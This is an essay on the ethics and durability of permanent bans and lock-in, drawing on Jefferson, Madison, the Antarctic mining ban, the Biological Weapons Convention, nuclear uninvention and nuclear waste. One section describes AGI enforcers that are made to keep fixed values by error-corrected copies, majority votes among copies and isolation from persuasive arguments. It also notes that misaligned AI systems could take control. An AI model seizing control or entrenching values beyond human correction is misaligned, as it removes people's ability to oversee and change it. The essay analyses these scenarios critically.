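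Jefferson expected the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He thought repeal was much harder than it sounds, because representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies and bribes corrupt them. People don't have to overcome these obstacles when a law expires on its own.

Jefferson's principle rules out both the permanent ban and the gamble that the ban's supporters want to stop. Someone with a usufruct has no right to use the property up, so a generation that gambled with the planet would wrong its successors at least as badly as one that left them debts.

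Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but would not work in practice. He thought a constitution that people kept remaking would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and if the factions failed to agree in time, the country would have no government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

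Madison also argued that the dead can leave the living with obligations. The living inherit improvements as well as land, and they owe something in return. Later generations may have a duty to help repay a debt taken on to repel an invader, since conquest would have harmed them too. Madison asked only that the living not owe more than they had received.

He relied on tacit consent, the idea that people accept an established law if they do not object to it. He argued that without tacit consent even majority rule would collapse, because nobody who came of age after a society adopted majority rule would have agreed to be bound by it.

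A ban that prevents a catastrophe resembles Madison's example of a debt taken on to repel an invader, because later generations bear some of the burden but also benefit. If the ban is a mistake, they bear the burden without the benefit. Tacit consent doesn't solve that problem, because silence is weak evidence of agreement when objecting would achieve nothing. Silence is stronger evidence when people could change the rule if enough of them wanted to.

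### Ulysses and his crew

Modern defenders of entrenchment often compare a constitution to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. *Ulysses Revisited*, by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, describes how people bind themselves by removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying them, or avoiding finding out about them. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* cites Spinoza for an early political version of the comparison. Spinoza wrote that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, but that even the kings could not repeal an established law.

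Elster later came to doubt the political comparison. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip telling him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but nearer the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Seip's remark fits a permanent ban on a technology very well, since nearly all the people it binds will be born after those who wrote it have died.

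The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a more systematic attack in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Waldron's objections and tries to answer them. Ulysses was calm when he gave his orders and knew the song would derange him, but Waldron argues that a nation that changes its mind is not usually deranged. Its citizens disagreed in good faith all along, and the balance of opinion has shifted, so nobody has grounds for calling the earlier majority's view the nation's true will. Real panics pass quickly, and a rule that delays decisions would deal with them. Ulysses's crew also had exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles, so in practice the judges decide.

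Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, calls participation in lawmaking "the right of rights". When people disagree about something they must decide together, everyone is entitled to take part on equal terms. Later generations cannot take part in a decision their ancestors made permanent.

Ulysses is a poor model for a ban lasting centuries. His judgement was better before he heard the Sirens than while he was listening to them, but the usual reason for keeping options open is that later people will know more. A ban that can't be repealed would force them to follow the judgement of people who knew less.

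The best replies to Waldron concern procedures. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes asks how inherited limits can be reconciled with the consent of the governed. By Kis's account, Holmes answers that people can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so fixed procedures give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Waldron replies that settling a procedure is not precommitment, because it doesn't aim to exclude any particular decision. Kis answers that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, and that sane people who disagree can have good reason to commit to the better ones. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because members of parliament use their own judgement too.

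Waldron also objects that a vote does not make an entrenched rule democratic, because voters could democratically adopt an undemocratic policy. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defends precommitment against this objection by asking what further conditions a constitutional right must meet. Even if these defences succeed, they support entrenching a good way of deciding about dangerous options, and entrenching the decision itself needs a further argument.

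In Germany, two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of the 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, but under Article 79 no amendment can abolish human dignity as a basic principle, democracy or the federal system. The drafters had lived through March 1933, when more than two-thirds of the deputies voting in the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament. Even so, Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution that they freely adopt.

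The German clauses mostly protect later people's ability to govern themselves, so someone who wants to keep options open can support them. The Corwin Amendment would have used the same legal device to protect slavery. An entrenched ban on a technology is easier to defend when, like the German clauses, it prevents something that would take away later people's power to choose. A weapon that could kill everyone would do that, but most uses of heritable gene editing would not. Waldron could still object that people will disagree about what the clauses mean and that a few judges will decide.

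### Enforcement without an end

Entrenched rules have always depended on people to uphold them, and people die, change their minds and lose wars. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these limits on how long a rule can last. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human. One rule they imagine AGI enforcing is a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

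To make such a ban last, its makers could train an AI that understands the ban and aims to uphold it, then store copies in many places, with digital error correction to repair any damage. Other AI systems would do the policing, and what they learn from it might gradually change their aims. To guard against that, the institution could ask a fresh copy of the original to rule on difficult cases. It could also put a case to several copies with different experiences and follow the majority. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of getting a case wrong, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI systems away from any philosophical argument that might change their values.

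An institution also has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution, backed by most of the world's economic and military power, has no serious rival. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building dangerous weapons, founding a competitor or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable like this for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

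All the safeguards preserve the original instruction, whether it was wise or foolish. A fresh copy of the AI would repeat the reasoning that led to the ban, and the majority would outvote any copy that had come to see the ban as a mistake. An institution able to enforce one ban like this could also enforce anything else its controllers wanted. It might not even face complaints. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that people may one day design the preferences of their successors, so a dictatorship would not need to spy on citizens it had made loyal from the start.

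For this to outweigh the original danger, the enforcer has to be likely both to last and to do harm. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that long-lasting institutions would be feasible, and do not claim that people will build them. They also assume that someone works out how to give an AI the aims its makers intend. If nobody does, they expect AI systems with other aims to take control, which would not help people who wanted to be free of the ban.

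Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is more sceptical about stability. Firms, cities and nations can live for a very long time but often change their values, and software decays even though copies can be preserved indefinitely. He doubts that an AI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind, shielded from new experience. Finnveden and colleagues address that problem by having their institution check its working systems against the original. Hanson's examples are still good evidence that long life alone doesn't produce fixed values. They are weaker evidence about an institution that deliberately devotes large resources to keeping its values fixed, since no firm or nation has ever had the tools to do that.

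### How a short ban could grow

An enforcer could also start with a brief hold on power and use it to gain a longer one. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a new world government make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. During those 10 years, they make another 20 very likely, and during those 20 they secure another 40. They may become impossible to remove long before they have the technology to rule for ever.

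The doubling makes the leaders far more likely to keep power for a very long time. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in each term. If every term lasts 10 years, they must survive 1,000 terms to last 10,000 years, and they have practically no chance. If the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, they pass 10,000 years after ten terms, and their chance of surviving that many is about 35%.

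Entrenchment can become more complete over time, as well as last longer. A group might secure its own position first and lock in particular laws later, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in. For instance, a treaty against a single weapon might start with a few inspectors and a ten-year mandate. The inspectors would ask for access to laboratories, then to private messages, then for the power to arrest people before they could act. Each request might be reasonable given the last. When the mandate came up for renewal, the inspectors might be the only people who knew enough to advise on it.

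No regime has yet locked in its ideology on the scale MacAskill has in mind. His historical examples include the crusade that wiped out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and the purges of Stalin and Pol Pot. They show that rulers often try to fix their ideology in place and will kill huge numbers of people to do it. They are weaker evidence that rulers can keep it in place, since Pol Pot lost power in under four years. MacAskill's argument relies on future rulers having better tools and perhaps much longer lives. Longer lives might matter less than he expects. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that dictators would rule only about four years longer on average if nobody aged.

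### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's remedy is to make important commitments explicitly temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should contain a reauthorisation clause, so that they lapse unless renewed. The term could be 20 years. If AI speeds up events so much that 20 years is too long, the term could instead be set in "subjective" time, measured, for instance, by the amount of computation done. MacAskill cites Jefferson's letter as support. He thinks such clauses suit decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, such as what rights to give AI systems and who should own the resources of space.

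MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements and began negotiating definitive ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. He says countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

Intelsat is good evidence that temporary terms can make an agreement easier to reach. It is weaker evidence about bans, because its members were running a service they all wanted to continue, whereas some of the people renewing a ban want to do what it forbids. The definitive agreements also took four years from the start of negotiations to take effect. A ban that lapsed during such a delay would leave a dangerous gap, which Intelsat avoided by keeping the interim terms in force until the new ones replaced them.

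MacAskill proposes several kinds of provisional limits on the use of space. Governments could ban ownership of certain resources, cap the amounts that anyone may use, or require international approval for each claim. The limits could cover launches into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or only resources beyond it. They could also start later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. He worries that whoever first captured much of the Sun's energy, which is about a billion times what reaches the Earth, could outgrow every rival without a war. He also worries that the first owners of star systems might keep them indefinitely if star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer.

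One of his suggestions is that any new space treaty could include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks it might meet little resistance now because hardly anyone expects such travel soon. Proposing it now is sensible, but when few people are paying attention, a careless clause is also easy to pass.

### The lock-in paradox

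Even a temporary ban needs some rules that are hard to change. If any government could cancel the reauthorisation clause, the next ambitious one might do so. MacAskill described this "lock-in paradox" in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in a passage that Hanson quotes. He argued that people need to "lock-in some institutions and ideas" to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He wanted to protect free speech, for example, so that better ideas could spread. He also suggested that international norms might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law restrains monopolies.

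Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations would itself be a likely route to lock-in, and that MacAskill had not considered this risk in his proposals. The criticism applies well to the population limit, because someone would have to decide how many people each country could have and enforce that number. Protecting free speech requires much less central power, and each country can do it separately.

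The paradox is less troubling if people fix only the means of changing their minds. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. They also cite a note in *The Precipice* where Ord suggests locking in the minimisation of lock-in. They argue for this on the grounds that small yearly risks add up, so the chance of falling into a bad state that nobody can leave will stay very low for ever only if people have already made some part of society permanently stable.

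Holmes and Kis could say much the same about procedures. But a list of endorsed changes still depends on the judgement of the people who write it. Almost everyone will be glad if they allow voting and forbid conquest, but if they also decide which arguments count as moral reflection, they bring back the problem they were trying to avoid.

### What happens at each renewal?

A renewable ban answers some of the objections well. Each generation can decide whether to keep it, so nobody lives indefinitely under a rule that only earlier generations accepted. If the danger disappears, people can let the ban lapse rather than lose the benefits of the banned option for ever. But at each renewal, they could also let the ban lapse while it is still needed.

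Suppose a ban remains necessary for 1,000 years, and each renewal carries a 2% chance that people wrongly let it lapse. Suppose also that if a ban were instead a mistake, evidence of this would appear at a random time during a term.

| Length of each term | Renewals in 1,000 years | Chance of at least one wrongful lapse | Average wait to review new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50 | 64% | 10 years |
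| 50 years | 20 | 33% | 25 years |
| 100 years | 10 | 18% | 50 years |

A lapse might not lead to disaster, because people might restore the ban before anyone used the option. If one wrongful lapse in ten ended in disaster, the risk over 1,000 years would be about 10% with 20-year terms and 2% with 100-year terms. The actual fraction would depend on the option. Making a mirror bacterium would presumably take a laboratory some time, unless it had already done all the lawful preparation and was waiting for the ban to expire. Expansion into space could be much quicker for an advanced society. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output might be enough to send small craft to every star system in the galaxy.

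The risk that a ban will lapse depends heavily on what happens when people cannot agree. Jefferson wanted laws to expire because factions and bribery make repeal difficult. Madison saw that the same obstacles make renewal difficult, so automatic expiry can end good laws as well as bad ones. A ban could instead have a compulsory review but stay in force, even in a deadlock, unless people voted to lift it.

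The better default depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do. Let s be the chance that the ban is still necessary when the vote deadlocks, D the harm from wrongly ending it and M the harm from wrongly keeping it. The expected harm is sD if the ban expires automatically and (1 − s)M if it continues. If the ban is 90% likely to be necessary, expiry is better only when wrongly keeping the ban would do more than nine times as much harm as wrongly ending it. That is very unlikely for mirror bacteria, so a ban on them should survive a deadlock. Such a large difference is more plausible for a medical technique whose dangers doctors could contain.

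A renewable ban does less to address the fear about enforcement, because inspectors have the same powers on any given day whether their mandate lasts 20 years or for ever. MacAskill's terms of 10, 20 and 40 years are a series of renewals, so an end date offers little protection if the people who benefit from an extension can arrange it. Giving the decision to people who don't run the enforcement would help, as would keeping every term the same length. In the earlier example, fixed terms cut the ban's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 35% to practically zero.

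In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) hopes that short periods of reflection, including brief pauses in AI development, could lead people to choose longer ones. He imagines a convention that has one month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If the delegates need more time, they adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. A commenter objected that this could just as well describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The commenter added that rulers have the same motive each time they extend their power, but people who deliberate may change their aims, so it is less clear why one round of deliberation should lead to a longer one.

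Dates alone don't distinguish the two cases. A better test is whether opponents of an extension can still speak, organise and win the next vote. MacAskill's treaty clause would keep the ban on settlement beyond the solar system in force until countries agreed to lift it, which avoids an accidental lapse. But if the agreement had to be unanimous, one government could keep everyone else in the solar system indefinitely. Requiring a large majority would be safer, provided that the states that lost the vote could not launch on their own.

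## Can an option be closed for good?

Antarctica has a mining ban that a single government can keep in force even if nearly all the others want to lift it. The states that adopted the ban had first negotiated a treaty that would have allowed mining under strict control, so they had to choose between keeping a dangerous option open and closing it.

### Mining in Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept the peace by neither recognising nor rejecting them. It had no rules for minerals, and a mine would have raised the question of who owned the ground. The consultative parties, the states that govern the continent together, therefore tried to agree on rules before anyone found minerals worth mining.

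In June 1988, after six years of talks, the Antarctic Treaty countries adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. The negotiators recognised in the preamble that mining could harm the Antarctic environment, but they assumed that some mining might be compatible with protecting it. A new commission would have had to agree unanimously before anyone could explore an area for minerals, and a company would then have needed a permit. A defender of open options would recommend something close to this, because nobody could have mined without a deliberate decision, and the rules would have been ready if the world ever badly needed the minerals.

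The convention could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim joined. On 22 May 1989, two months after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the two leaders considered mining incompatible with protecting a fragile region that scientists needed for monitoring global change. Other governments soon agreed, and they negotiated a replacement in just under a year. They adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and it took effect in January 1998, after all 26 states that were then consultative parties had ratified it.

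The two treaties are less different than they look, since a single objector could have blocked exploration under the convention and can block repeal of the mining ban under the Madrid Protocol. But the convention would have created a permanent body to consider applications, and companies would have had a reason to keep applying. Under the Protocol, anyone who wants to mine must first persuade governments to change the treaty.

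### How the mining ban could end

Article 7 of the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) forbids "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The ban has no end date. People often mistakenly call it a 50-year ban because a separate article makes one way of changing the Protocol available after 50 years.

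| Route | What it takes | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | Unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, of which there are now 29 | Any time |
| Review conference | Any consultative party can call one. A majority of all parties must adopt the change, including 20 of the original 26. Three-quarters of the consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26 | 2048 |
| Withdrawal | A review conference must have adopted a change that has still not taken effect three years later. A party can then leave on two years' notice | About 2053 |

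An amendment can lift the ban only if a binding system for regulating mining replaces it. In the terms used earlier, the ban is an entrenched conditional prohibition.

The third route weakens the veto. Suppose 25 of the original states ratify a change and one refuses. The ban stays in force for everyone, but after three years the states that want to mine can start to leave. The ban could then bind only countries with no wish to mine. The United States had insisted on an exit of this kind. The exit is also a useful safeguard against a mistaken ban. If each of the 26 states had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a good change, the same error rate used earlier for ten states, the chance that at least one would refuse is 74%.

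A few states could not use this exit on their own, because 20 of the original 26 would first have to vote for a change. *Introducing the Protocol*, by ASOC, a coalition that campaigns for Antarctic conservation, calls any change in 2048 very unlikely.

### The ban in 2026

Formal support for the ban is strong. Daily Maverick's *The Empire strikes ice* (2025) reports that 29 states reaffirmed it in mid-2023. The treaty states met again in Hiroshima in May 2026, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) marked the Protocol's 35th anniversary without mentioning mining. The unanimity rule that makes the ban hard to lift also makes new protections hard to add. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that an overwhelming majority at the meeting wanted special protection for the emperor penguin, but China and Russia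 opposed it and the proposal failed.

The main dispute is over a Russian ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*. Russia told the Hiroshima meeting that the ship had carried out seismic surveys off Antarctica in the 2024–25 season, but during that season its tracking signal placed it in the Baltic, about 18,500 km away. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) concludes that the ship broadcast a false position while looking for oil and gas, which the ban forbids. Russia maintains that the surveys are scientific. But the ship belongs to Rosgeo, the state mineral explorer, and in 2019 a Rosgeo subsidiary discussed surveys of the same waters, by the same methods, as part of an assessment of Antarctica's mineral potential.

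A seismic survey works the same way whether its purpose is to study the continent's history or to find oil. Article 7 permits the first and forbids the second, so inspectors would have to establish the survey's purpose. The Protocol lets them board ships and visit bases, and American inspectors visited Russian and Chinese stations in January 2026, but they would have to find a survey ship before they could board it. Drilling for oil would be much harder to hide, because a platform has to stay in place for years and tankers have to visit it. The ban is therefore easier to enforce against mining than against preparations for it.

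The ban on Antarctic mining has also never faced a hard test, because no mine there has yet been worth opening. That may change as the ice melts. *Emergence of Antarctic mineral resources in a warming world* (Lucas, Richards and colleagues, 2026) projects that melting could expose up to about 120,000 square kilometres of new land over the next three centuries, increasing ice-free ground by about 550%. The paper expects some of this land to contain minerals and mining to become more profitable. An expert in Live Science's *Antarctica hides huge caches of gold, silver, copper and iron* doubts that this alone would change how states govern the continent, since mining there would remain very difficult.

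Even without these doubts, 28 years is a short record. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 57% chance of lasting that long, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date either. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A party may leave on three months' notice. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents, remained a party but was soon running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

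Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories founded in the early 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove anything until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

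The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments that complied had no way to prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing among other things that it would not catch cheats.

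That argument had some merit. A factory needs much the same fermenters to grow bacteria for a vaccine as for a weapon, and the convention allows such factories because medicine depends on them. As with Article 7 in Antarctica, whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. The convention bans making the weapons but leaves in place the people and equipment that could make them.

Inspection helps where there is something distinctive to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a standing inspectorate, which confirmed in 2023 that every state with a declared stockpile had destroyed it. But international investigators found that Syria had used sarin, a nerve agent, after joining in 2013. Inspectors had overseen the destruction of the weapons Syria declared, but Syria had not declared them all.

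A ban that removes only permission can still be worth having. It stops governments that want to obey the law and forces the rest to work in secret, which is slow and expensive. When Pasechnik defected, the convention also gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand that the programme end. But the option remains available, and most states keeping their word would be little protection against a weapon that could kill everyone.

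### Could people forget how to make a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons can to some extent be uninvented, though many people say they cannot. Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes from them. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, so they can pass it on in a document. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. People acquire it through practice, usually beside someone who already has it.

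If designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, the ability can die out. Suppose every state stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers retired without training successors. The blueprints might survive, but rebuilding the weapons would be closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected that producing plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

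Later bomb programmes also suggest that written knowledge is not enough. If it were, the second and third countries to build a bomb should have been much quicker than the first. The United States took about three years. The Soviet Union took four from the start of its crash programme in 1945, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the American bomb. Britain took more than five after its government decided to build a bomb in 1947, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The comparison is imperfect, because war had badly damaged Britain and the Soviet Union, and they had less money and also had to build their own plutonium plants.

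MacKenzie and Spinardi also spoke to weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement gained from years of designing and testing bombs. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and Gusterson (2005) describes how its laboratories then tried to use simulation to train new scientists to look after devices they could not test. Even a new glue in an ageing weapon could make design teams nervous. In the 2000s, American engineers found that they could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which they needed to refurbish a submarine warhead. Their predecessors had kept few records, and most of the people who knew the process had left. The engineers eventually recovered the process, but it took them years.

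An experiment from the 1960s is the evidence most difficult to reconcile with the uninvention argument. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They chose the harder of the two basic designs because the easier one did not seem challenging enough, and within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test whether they could solve the engineering problems that had surprised scientists at Los Alamos. But the easier design is so simple that the United States dropped a bomb of that type on Hiroshima without testing it first.

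For a crude bomb, then, the material may be a bigger obstacle than the skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country would need besides the will to build a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Anyone starting again would also know that a bomb is possible, which nobody knew for certain in 1942, and would have far better computers and machine tools. If the world still had nuclear power stations, people would keep using many of the related skills.

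In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. He thinks irreversible disarmament would mean dismantling all of these, not just one.

Forgetting how to build a weapon would make rebuilding it take longer, which would give other countries more time to discover the work. Suppose they have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret weapons programme. A one-year programme has a 70% chance of finishing unnoticed, and a five-year programme has about a 17% chance. The Soviet biological programme shows that relying on delay can fail badly, because another year adds little to the chance of discovery when a secret is well kept.

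Forgetting has dangers too. Inspectors need to know how a bomb is made to recognise someone making one, so they would have to preserve some of the knowledge the plan is meant to destroy. Countries that kept their promises would also lose their skills first, which would give a country that cheated a longer lead. It is easier never to acquire the knowledge, and some scientists propose doing this by stopping short of the mirror ribosome. Physical destruction has similar limits, since laboratories still hold the smallpox virus decades after vaccination wiped out the disease.

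### How long do ordinary laws last?

Two treaties and one type of weapon are a small sample, and writers chose them because they are interesting. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has more systematic evidence. He tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900 to see which were in force decades later.

His method, a regression discontinuity design, relies on luck playing a part in close votes. Policies that win 70% of the vote probably differ in many ways from those that win 30%, but policies that win 50.5% and 49.5% should be much alike, and something as trivial as the weather could have decided which passed. If more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force 40 years later, the vote itself probably made the difference.

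Passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. For example, if 20% of the policies that narrowly failed had become law some other way after 40 years, more than 60% of those that narrowly passed would still be in force. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in state and federal legislation and in referendums abroad.

These were mostly ordinary policies that a later majority could change. He also found that differences between states, such as how hard it is to get a question onto the ballot, mattered little. Policies that attracted more public interest were less likely to last. This suggests that many laws survive because hardly anyone tries to repeal them, and that entrenchment may add less than its supporters and critics expect. However, the differences between American states are small compared with the hurdles in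 the Madrid Protocol.

Supporters who lose a close vote often try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study local votes on land conservation. Towns where a proposal barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than towns where one barely passed. This matters for bans because people who want what is banned also have a reason to keep trying.

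The ban in the earlier example was worth having only if later people had more than a 75% chance of lifting it. Freitas-Groff's results on persistence don't measure the chance of lifting a mistaken ban, because he did not separate mistaken policies from sound ones, but they give some reason to doubt that it is high. They are weaker evidence about international bans, because a state can enforce its own laws but no comparable authority enforces treaties.

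### Technologies that people left alone

Another source of evidence is technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas argues that a surprising number of promising technologies were delayed, abandoned or never built, even when many people at the time thought them inevitable. He had listed about 160 candidates, but cautioned that many needed much more investigation. The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people resisted despite a strong incentive to use them. Its cases include geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

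Such lists show that people don't always build whatever they can. They are much less useful for estimating how often restraint works, because nobody has listed all the times people tried to hold back and failed.

It is also hard to tell restraint from lack of interest. One reader of Maas's work questioned the example of early electric cars, which supposedly lost to petrol cars partly because drivers thought petrol engines more masculine. The reader suspected that the batteries were too poor. If so, nobody resisted a temptation, and it is no surprise that electric cars returned once batteries improved. The absence of mining in Antarctica might also reflect a lack of interest.

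Secrecy distorts the lists in the other direction. A researcher compiling such a list in 1985 could reasonably have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons, although it was secretly running a weapons program. Some of the successes on today's lists may also be violations that nobody has discovered.

Every case of restraint could also still end. Germany gave up nuclear power but could build reactors again, and nobody knows whether the restraint on geoengineering will survive another few decades of warming. A list of such cases can show that people have held back so far, but a permanent prohibition has to last through circumstances that none of those people have faced yet.

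### What lasting bans have in common

With so few good cases, any list of features that make bans last is partly a guess. How much governments give up by obeying seems to matter most. The mining ban has held while mining was unprofitable, and the United States could give up biological weapons in 1969 because it had nuclear ones. When obeying a ban requires little sacrifice, a legal hurdle can protect it from a passing change of mood, but the hurdle is unlikely to hold for centuries against governments that badly want what the ban forbids.

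The next most important factor is probably visibility, which depends more on the activity than on the treaty. Inspectors can spot a mine or a uranium enrichment plant more easily than a fermenter or a seismic survey with an innocent explanation. A ban also lasts longer if breaking it requires something rare, such as plutonium, because a few governments can then guard the supply.

| | Antarctic mining | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria |
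|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of obeying | Low so far | Low for states with other weapons | Low |
| Would others notice a breach? | Yes for mining, not always for surveys | Often not | Probably not |
| Does it take rare materials? | No, but it takes large and expensive equipment | No | No |
| What the ban leaves in place | Ships, drilling skills and survey data | Laboratories, factories and trained staff | Mirror molecules and the skills to make them |
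| Record | No mining in 28 years | A huge violation lasting about two decades | None yet |

Mirror bacteria look like a good candidate for a lasting ban because we would seem to lose little by giving them up. But violations would probably be hard to detect, as with biological weapons, and mirror bacteria are more dangerous in one respect, since a single breach could be enough to defeat the purpose of the ban. The great advantage is that nobody can make them yet, so governments could still keep the last steps from becoming routine laboratory skills. That was no longer possible for anthrax in 1972 or for the atomic bomb after 1945.

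## When does waiting hand the problem to later generations? The case of nuclear waste

The authority in the valley kept its option to build by doing nothing, and the land would still have been there even if everyone had forgotten about it. Spent nuclear fuel is different because somebody has to look after it for as long as the decision is postponed. Engineers, officials and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is fair to leave that work to people who were not born when the reactors were running.

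### The waste and where it might go

Fuel leaves a reactor hot and intensely radioactive, so operators keep it in pools of cooled water for at least ten years. They can then move it to dry casks, usually made of steel. *Nuclear waste as a socio-technical problem* (Hansson, 2023) estimates that about 400,000 tonnes of high-level waste are in interim storage, spread over hundreds of sites. If a pool's cooling system fails, the water can boil away and the fuel can release radioactive material, which was one of the main fears at Fukushima in 2011. Casks don't need pumps, but they need guards, inspections and eventually replacement. The waste stays dangerous far longer than any cask lasts. Half of its plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, and about 6% after 100,000 years.

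Most countries with nuclear power plan to bury the waste several hundred metres down in stable rock. In the method that Sweden and Finland have chosen, copper canisters sit in bentonite clay inside bedrock. *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tondel and Lindahl, 2019) reports that planners expect these three barriers to hold the waste for 100,000 years. Workers seal the tunnels once they are full, and after that nobody should have to do anything, which engineers call passive safety.

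### The case against storing it for ever

In 1995 the waste committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published a collective opinion on the ethics of burying nuclear waste. The committee accepted that indefinite storage has attractions. Each generation could pass the waste to the next, together with the skills and money to deal with it, so each would have as many choices as the one before. The committee called this idea a "rolling present" and rejected it.

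The committee's main reason was that nobody should presume later societies will be stable. Storage works only if every one of them stays competent, solvent and willing. People also get used to a nearby store and gradually stop thinking about it, and the risk grows as maintenance slips. The committee also thought that the people who had the electricity should bear the cost of the waste. Finally, it argued that a generation that puts off burial because storage is cheaper, or because technology may improve, cannot expect its successors to decide differently.

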